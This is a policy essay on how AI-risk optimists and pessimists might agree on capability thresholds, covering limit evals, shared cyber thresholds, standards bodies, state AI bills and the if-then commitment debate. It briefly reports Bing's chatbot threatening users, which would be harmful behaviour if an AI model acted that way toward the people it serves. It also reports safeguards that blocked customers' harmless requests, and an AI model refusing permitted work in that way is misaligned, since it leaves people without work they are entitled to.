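A limit eval is useful even before anyone runs it, because developers can check for the skills it requires with tests that are easier to run. If a model clearly lacks one of these skills, both sides should agree that it would fail the limit eval, as long as they trust that the developer elicited the model's best performance.

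If a model passes the limit eval, it might still be unable to cause real harm outside a controlled setting. But no practical test would be left to check this, so Karnofsky thinks developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. In the invented example, the pessimist wanted safeguards once the chance that the model had reached level 3 passed about 6%, while the optimist wanted to wait until it reached 62.5%. Karnofsky's rule could resolve this disagreement by having both act on the same test result.

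They would still have to agree on what counts as a pass. Amateurs might succeed in 5% of attempts or in 50%, and someone has to decide what rate is high enough. A similar problem arose in Anthropic's trials with written laboratory protocols, where Opus 4.5 fell just short of the warning level of twice the baseline. A pessimist could fairly ask why the level was 2 times the baseline and not 1.5, and an optimist could reply that a doubled score is weak evidence of how much risk the model adds.

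A hard enough test can settle whether a model has a capability, provided that the two sides agree on the pass mark first. Even if the model clearly passes, they could still disagree about how dangerous the capability is, because the test doesn't measure how many people would misuse it or how well society would defend itself.

### One minimum for every company

Anterola and colleagues propose common thresholds for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a shared way to measure whether a model has crossed them. The thresholds would be minimums, so any company could adopt stricter ones. The aim is to stop a company with lax thresholds from pressuring the others to relax theirs.

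| Area | Proposed minimum | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least some of the time | No model released before 2026 had done this |
| Biological weapons | None yet | The companies' wording is similar, but nobody has the estimates needed to apply a common threshold |
| AI research | AI progress runs at five times its earlier pace for at least three months | All three companies' existing wording can accommodate it |

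The cyber threshold is the most promising. Anterola and colleagues set it between never completing the attack and sometimes completing it, because a cutoff such as a 5% success rate would be harder to defend. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed it in April 2026, although Anthropic had no cyber threshold of its own.

The two sides could still disagree about the test conditions. Models do better when they can generate more text during the attack, so the proposal sets a limit of 100 million tokens. A model that fails every attempt under this limit might succeed under a higher one.

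The number of attempts also affects whether a model crosses the threshold. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But with the type of interval they use, a single success meets this requirement. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would therefore have an 18% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A pessimist would presumably want 100 attempts and an optimist ten, but this is a much narrower dispute than one about the probability of catastrophe.

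The two sides would find it harder to agree on what should happen next. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

These figures depend on illustrative guesses and exclude any benefit from using AI for defence. An optimist could also object that about 73% of the damage comes from phishing and other common crimes, which are not catastrophes. Even if better defences eliminated all of that damage, about $18 billion would remain. The proposed threshold doesn't depend on the estimate, so the two sides could agree on when to act and still disagree about which safeguards are enough.

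In biology, Anterola and colleagues would need estimates of how much AI helps with each stage of an attack. They want a threshold based on the hardest stages, such as acquiring the pathogen and spreading it, because help with the easy stages makes little difference while the hard ones remain. But some of the hard stages may have several routes. If each way of acquiring a pathogen works 10% of the time, an attacker with three independent ways has about a 27% chance of acquiring it, compared with 10% for an attacker with only one.

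Experts disagree about to what extent such alternatives exist, and Anterola and colleagues don't try to settle the question. This disagreement is a technical version of the familiar dispute between optimists and pessimists over whether killing very large numbers of people will remain difficult.

For AI research, the method was to look for the least demanding threshold that the companies had already accepted in some form. This is a good way to get companies to agree, but it does little for a pessimist. In the invented example, a company with a threshold at level 2 and a company with one at level 3 would share a minimum at level 3. The optimistic company gives up nothing. The pessimistic company gains some assurance that its rival will act at level 3, but none that it will act at level 2.

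Companies that coordinate may also face legal problems. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, commits its signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord might protect them if it works as a waiver, but whether it does is uncertain.

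### Agreeing on who decides

The two sides could also leave the threshold open and agree on who should set it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for AI. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. By September, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

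The companies first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would be quite different from FINRA, which a federal agency supervises and most brokers have to join. If membership is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a threshold can leave.

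Both sides have reasons to distrust a body run by the largest developers. A pessimist would worry that it would set thresholds that put little burden on its members, and an optimist at a smaller company might expect it to use safety rules to keep competitors out.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice, but a government body's decisions would depend on who was in government. President Trump has called claims about AI risk a "hoax", so a pessimist might not trust his appointees. If his successor were more worried about the risk, an optimist might not trust that president's appointees either.

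Outside reviewers have the same problem unless someone tells them what to check. Under the White House Accord, companies should have an independent party assess their controls. But National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the agreement doesn't set detailed standards for what auditors must test or name any auditors. The two sides are left to argue over who the auditors should be, as they would have over the certifying bodies in California's SB 813.

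A rule that updates itself would leave fewer decisions to an appointed body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. If lawmakers used this definition to decide which systems need an audit, nobody would have to keep revising a numerical threshold. But a system would no longer need an audit once the best ones were more than a year ahead of it, even though it was no less dangerous. An optimist might well accept this, and a pessimist would object for the same reason as with SB 1047's cost test.

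The parties could instead agree on a temporary threshold and a date for revising it. Anthropic tried a looser version of this when its earlier policy, in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, left some thresholds and safeguards for "a future iteration of this policy". Cyberattacks were one of the areas left for later, and Anthropic never set a threshold for them. A firm date would help, and so would a default threshold that applies if the parties can't agree on a new one, though they would then argue about the default.

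They would also have to believe that a revision would come in time, so a promise to revise the threshold is worth less to someone who thinks a catastrophe may come first. In the 2023 debate over scaling policies, one defender expected AI's growing economic importance to create many opportunities for better rules. He thought the critic he was answering doubted this mainly because the critic expected AI to advance very quickly.

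People who distrust a body can still accept its decisions if they limit how much it can decide. In the invented example, suppose the body may set the threshold only at level 2 or level 3. If it chooses level 2, the optimist has to pay $1 billion for safeguards that the optimist expects to prevent only $160 million of damage, a net loss of $840 million. If it chooses level 3, the pessimist goes without $1 billion of safeguards that the pessimist expects would have prevented $1.6 billion of damage, a net loss of $600 million. Both might prefer to accept that risk if the alternative is no threshold.

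A method that both sides accept works best when no single decision is disastrous. A pessimist who fears extinction could not make up for one lax decision by winning the next. But even that pessimist might let a body they distrust run tests, if both sides had fixed the rules in advance and could check the results. They would find it much harder to let that body decide how much risk is tolerable.

### Which proposal removes the most disagreement?

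Limit evals seem to remove the most disagreement. They give both sides a test result to act on and a way to handle uncertainty about what a model can do. Developers could also use them for several kinds of danger. The two sides would still have to settle the pass mark, but they can debate it without first agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

Common thresholds come second. In cybersecurity, they would settle more than limit evals alone would, because they include a pass mark. But biology has no common threshold yet, and the one for AI research mostly reflects what companies already accept.

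Delegation ranks third, though it would rank first if both sides trusted the same body. It can produce a decision without changing anyone's mind, which is valuable when the alternative is a stalemate. But for now, the two sides would probably spend much of their effort arguing over who gets appointed.

Limits on tolerable risk come last because they mainly settle how much risk people should accept, while the optimists and pessimists in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment disagreed mostly about how large the risk was. The two groups would need to agree on the size of the risk before they could turn a limit of 10^-4 a year into a threshold.

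## Is the dispute over thresholds really the old dispute, and is moving it there a failure?

People who argue about a threshold may really be arguing about how dangerous AI is, but they may also be protecting a business or may distrust the official who would enforce the rule. The relocation argument is right only if views of the danger explain much of what people want. Even then, moving the dispute could be an improvement, because a narrow question is often easier to make progress on than a broad one.

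### What would show that it is the same dispute?

If the dispute over thresholds is the old dispute about AI risk, people's estimates of the danger should predict which thresholds and safeguards they want, and people should stay on the same sides and give the same reasons. In the fight over SB 1047, people with strong views on catastrophe mostly took the side those views would suggest. But hardly anyone asked for a different compute threshold, and some companies whose leaders had warned of extinction wanted the state to adopt weaker rules or none.

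The reasons match better, judging by the statements that Casper and colleagues collected, because the same doubt about evidence serves as a reason not to act on fears about AI in general and as a reason to reject a specific bill. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimating the probability of disaster from very advanced AI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimates. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until people understand the marginal risks of AI. Newsom and Lofgren then used the lack of evidence as an argument against SB 1047.

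People can ask for more evidence without being optimists, though. Casper and colleagues describe those who ask for it as a diverse group who don't always agree, and warn against judging them by isolated quotations.

### Critics who accept the danger but oppose the bills

The hardest cases for the relocation argument are people who say they take catastrophic risk seriously and still oppose each bill meant to reduce it. Salib discusses three of them: Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein. He considers them unusually honest and incisive, so he doesn't accuse them of secretly being optimists.

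Frazier had four main objections to New York's RAISE Act: the fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones; the attorney general had limited resources and might use them badly; words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous; and there might be too few independent auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had made mostly similar objections to SB 1047, and worried that it would burden small open-source developers more than large companies.

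Almost any law is open to such objections, so Salib thought rejecting a flawed bill made sense only if you could describe a better one and had reason to expect Congress to offer it. He thought these bills met the critics' own criteria fairly well, because both exempted developers that spent less than $100 million on training, barred private lawsuits and let companies choose their own safeguards.

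In the earlier invented example, suppose a model is at capability level 3 and poor enforcement cuts the share of the risk that a law removes from 80% to 20%. The optimist and the pessimist agree about this flaw. The pessimist still expects the law to prevent $4 billion of losses and the safeguards to cost $1 billion, so he supports it. The optimist expects it to prevent only $0.4 billion of losses, so he opposes it. Without the flaw, both would have supported the law.

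So a critic can be sincere about enforcement even if their estimate of the danger determines whether bad enforcement is reason enough to reject the bill. But someone who shared the pessimist's estimate would also oppose the bill if they expected it to remove only 2% of the risk. We can't tell these two critics apart by their votes. Nor does it help that both agree AI "could" cause a disaster, since someone who puts the chance at one in 5,000 can agree with that too.

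Frazier's own case is mainly about who should regulate. In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025), he argued that liability based on reasonableness often deals poorly with harms from AI, and called for a more centralised approach. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* summarises his view that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make rules consistent, enforceable and fair. This is a coherent position for someone worried about AI, but it doesn't meet Salib's point that no federal law was on offer. (Frazier wrote two weeks before Salib did.)

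Salib's predictions have a mixed record. He expected no federal safety law soon, and Congress had not passed one by late November 2026. He was also right that states might copy one another instead of writing incompatible rules. All three critics had supported a federal ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, according to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI).

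But Salib also warned that if bills like SB 1047 failed, the likely result would be worse law or none. A year after the SB 1047 veto, California passed SB 53, which omits the "unreasonable risk" standard that critics had called vague. Whether SB 53 is worse than SB 1047 depends largely on how much danger you think the newer law leaves in place.

### Money, rivals and distrust of the state

Commercial interest explains some of the opposition. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in New York in 2025. It also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other state bills. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy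 had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. The article's authors later added that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say which ones.

Commercial interest is hard to separate from belief, because people who expect AI to be safe are more likely to invest in it. The most useful cases are those where the two would lead to different positions. Anthropic's leaders fear catastrophe, but the company asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047, which fits commercial interest better than optimism about AI. Most start-ups would never have spent enough on training for RAISE to cover them, so their direct interest doesn't explain why a group claiming to speak for innovators fought it. Investors may have feared later laws, owned shares in larger developers, or disliked regulation.

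An argument can also suit an industry that isn't paying its author. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an opinion piece on the New York State Senate's website, calls an article by Frazier and Adam Thierer "the Big Tech position", while granting that it has elements of truth. People who worry about AI can face the same suspicion. One commenter on Karnofsky's post about Anthropic's 2026 policy was astonished that others had ignored how much money Karnofsky and Amodei stood to make from the company.

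Some critics mainly distrust the state. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects to the authority the bill gave the attorney general and other officials. Optimists and pessimists about AI risk could both hold this view.

Other groups say that they share the goal but that the rules won't work. The coalition in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* wants safe AI but calls RAISE's burdens unworkable. Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze* argues that by regulating only the developers of frontier models, RAISE would chill innovation without making AI much safer. Any group can easily say it wants AI to be safe, so these statements are weak evidence of how worried the groups are.

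Worries about foreign competition are more closely tied to views of how dangerous AI is. Salib quotes a 2025 speech in which Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. People can fear both AI and losing a race to build it, but they have to compare the two dangers to choose between slowing down and staying ahead.

Different estimates of AI risk seem to explain a good part of the disputes over how much safety is enough. They explain less of the disputes over who should regulate, and very little of where legislators have set compute thresholds.

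### What has moving the dispute gained?

It is very hard to determine whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but an experiment can test whether novices using a particular model can finish a particular laboratory task. Such an experiment is expensive, but optimists and pessimists can both watch it. Even if the result were ambiguous, they would learn something they wouldn't have learned by repeating their general views.

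Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says that when he helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, he hoped to push companies to build safeguards urgently, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to spread knowledge of the risks. A voluntary pause across the industry was never one of his main goals.

The evidence is strongest for safeguards, such as the defences against jailbreaks that Karnofsky credits to Anthropic's policy. Researchers prioritised the filters that block weapons requests largely because the policy required them. Karnofsky is unsure whether this was worth the effort, which included handling complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked. He is also judging his own project, though he criticises it in the same post.

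The claim that these commitments created new tests is weaker. Karnofsky himself points out that interest in testing AI for dangerous capabilities came before the idea of if-then commitments. The commitments probably did more to make companies act on the results.

Disclosure may be the easiest gain for both sides to use. Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, and Karnofsky says staff who want to loosen a safeguard now often hear that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Without a duty to document risks, companies have a reason not to write them down. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help the other side in court, and a 1981 case that Ford lost partly because of this kind of evidence. If every large developer has to document its risks, pessimists can look for warning signs in the records,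 and optimists can point to models that turned out to be harmless.

Karnofsky is less satisfied with the effect on regulation. Much of the most promising legislation requires companies to have something like a scaling policy, but he didn't think any of it had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He found that policymakers care enormously about what companies can do without slowing down, so requiring what developers already do is much easier.

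### A compromise with whom?

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky called responsible scaling policies a "robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. He was himself worried enough to write that, if it were all up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately.

One critic replied that strong opposition to these policies already showed the compromise wasn't robust. Another reader defended Karnofsky by listing the people he had in mind. Some thought catastrophic risks were far off or ridiculous. Some thought the risks were real but expected safety research to keep up, helped by more powerful models. Others thought the risks were real but small enough that keeping the US ahead of other countries mattered more.

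All these people were more optimistic than Karnofsky. The critic answered that he could just as well call global limits on computing power a robustly good compromise with everyone, and add in a footnote that "everyone" meant only people more pessimistic than himself. Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant people who wanted less caution, because he thought compromising with them was the most likely way to make progress.

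The critic was right about the wording, because a compromise that leaves out the people most worried can't settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists. But Karnofsky's reason was practical. In 2023, the people who wanted less caution were in a better position to block new rules.

The critic also doubted that weak first versions would become stricter, and asked for an example of an industry where this had happened within five years. In aviation it had taken decades and many crashes. Karnofsky expected company policies to change faster than industry standards. They did change quickly, but Anthropic's most important change, in 2026, was to stop promising a pause. The objection still holds for voluntary policies. State law has given company frameworks more force, but still lets companies rewrite them.

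### Would direct advocacy have achieved more?

The discussion under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* returned to a choice that people worried about AI had faced three years earlier. They could tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and ask for direct limits, or ask for commitments that would apply only once a model became dangerous. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the discussion took place, had favoured direct limits. He estimated that about 60% of the talent and funding had gone to the conditional approach.

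Habryka thought this had been a huge waste. He argued that no company or country had really signed on, and that the few that came close had regretted it. "If-then commitments are dead," he wrote. One participant who had disagreed with him in the past conceded that Habryka's view had held up better. A defender of the policies said people should now put less weight on them, because they depended on becoming regulation and he thought that had become extremely unlikely.

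Karnofsky, by contrast, had found political support for slowing AI in any way much weaker than he had hoped, and he thought this counted even more against asking for an immediate pause. He had seen laws that made companies report on very large training runs, but almost no interest in limiting the size of those runs. With hindsight, he also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point Anthropic's original policy called for, because the earlier pause would have denied researchers the chance to study stronger models and prevented almost no additional risk.

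Habryka replied that a sudden pause in 2023 had never been feasible and was not what he meant. He wanted measures that slow AI gradually, such as liability for harm, taxes on AI chips and moratoriums on data centres. His examples of progress were SB 1047, which would have made developers liable, and calls for data-centre moratoriums from politicians such as Bernie Sanders. He admitted that many of those calls rested on environmental arguments he found confused.

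Habryka and Karnofsky couldn't easily compare results because they classified the same laws differently. Habryka counted the EU's AI Act as direct regulation because its duties apply to every frontier developer as soon as it takes effect. Karnofsky counted the EU's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, as a success for the conditional approach. Another commenter pointed out that the Code lets developers proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and asked why Karnofsky thought no regulation had come close to requiring a pause.

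SB 1047 would have combined liability with an if-then rule. The bill required developers to test their models and keep dangerous ones off the market, although Habryka said it did not depend on capability tests at all.

They also disagreed about how much effort the conditional approach had taken up. Habryka at first said most of Anthropic's safety work had revolved around its scaling policy, but lowered his estimate to about 15–20% of the company's work after Karnofsky objected. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said only two or three of its current staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another commenter named fourteen who had been involved in AI safety in some way for years. These counts measure different things. Habryka thought good organisers and communicators were scarcer than technical researchers anyway.

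Karnofsky has the better argument about the laws that passed. The American state laws mostly require frameworks and disclosure, and none limits training. Habryka's claim that nobody signed on is too strong, given the Seoul commitments and the safeguards companies built.

His objection about lost effort still stands. If direct advocacy received much less money and talent, its poor results don't show whether it would have succeeded with more. The data-centre proposals are weak evidence that it would have, because so much of their support came from people worried about something else.

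Karnofsky and Habryka both take catastrophic risk seriously, so their disagreement isn't simply the old one between optimists and pessimists. But Karnofsky acknowledged that someone with a certain view of the risk might consider everything the conditional approach had achieved worthless. He thinks small improvements reduce the danger a little, while someone who expects disaster unless safety improves dramatically would see little value in better filters and longer reports.

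### When does waiting for evidence become delay?

Under conditional commitments, restrictions apply only once somebody shows that a model may be dangerous. Casper and colleagues argue that such demands for evidence can favour delay. Companies control much of the evidence about their own systems. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Requiring evidence before restrictions apply therefore gives companies a reason to withhold it.

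Some evidence also arrives too late. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. An AI developer with years of harmless releases could neglect warnings for the same reason.

To show that industries have used this tactic before, Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess who wrote three similar statements. One came from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the letter Lofgren organised against SB 1047. The examples show that people can use a demand for evidence to protect an industry, but not that they are doing so now. Casper and colleagues chose past cases in which the danger turned out to be real, and opponents of rules against dangers that came to nothing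 presumably said much the same.

Their remedy is to treat limits on what developers may do differently from disclosure rules. Ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits, though not always a decisive one. It is also a reason to require registration, risk assessments and incident reports now, because these produce the missing evidence. This largely answers people who oppose disclosure rules for lack of proof. But it doesn't settle how much evidence should trigger limits, which is what optimists and pessimists disagree about most.

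Karnofsky had imagined a single threshold that models would cross early enough for serious risk to be prevented, but late enough for the evidence to win support for global action. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect one, because the evidence on Anthropic's models was still ambiguous more than nine months after the company introduced its ASL-3 safeguards. This is a serious problem for conditional commitments and the pessimist's strongest objection to them, and nobody in the exchange answered it.

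### Does the optimist give too much away?

Optimists also have a complaint, because accepting an if-then commitment means conceding that AI might become dangerous enough to restrict. Optimists may also expect the threshold to fall and the duties to grow once the state has officials to monitor it.

Casper and colleagues consider a similar objection to disclosure rules, that they could lead to stricter rules. They accept that this can happen, but reply that legislators would still have to decide to go further, and would do so because the new information had persuaded them. This is a good answer if the information is balanced, but a weaker one if officials notice every alarming test result and ignore the reassuring ones.

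Thresholds have not fallen so far. California, New York and Illinois all kept the 10^26 FLOP figure from SB 1047, and Anthropic has mostly made its capability thresholds harder to cross. But a fixed figure covers more models as training runs grow, and Illinois added yearly audits to the duties it copied. There is therefore some support for the optimist's fear that duties will grow, but very little for the fear of ever lower thresholds.

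Optimists have a stronger objection to how companies have handled doubt about whether a model is dangerous. Conditional commitments appealed to optimists because they expected these to require little more than testing unless a dangerous capability appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI then added safeguards to models that nobody had shown to be dangerous. The burden was modest, but the safeguards sometimes blocked customers' harmless requests. Waiting for proof of danger would meet this objection, but it would leave pessimists without safeguards until a model had already proved dangerous.
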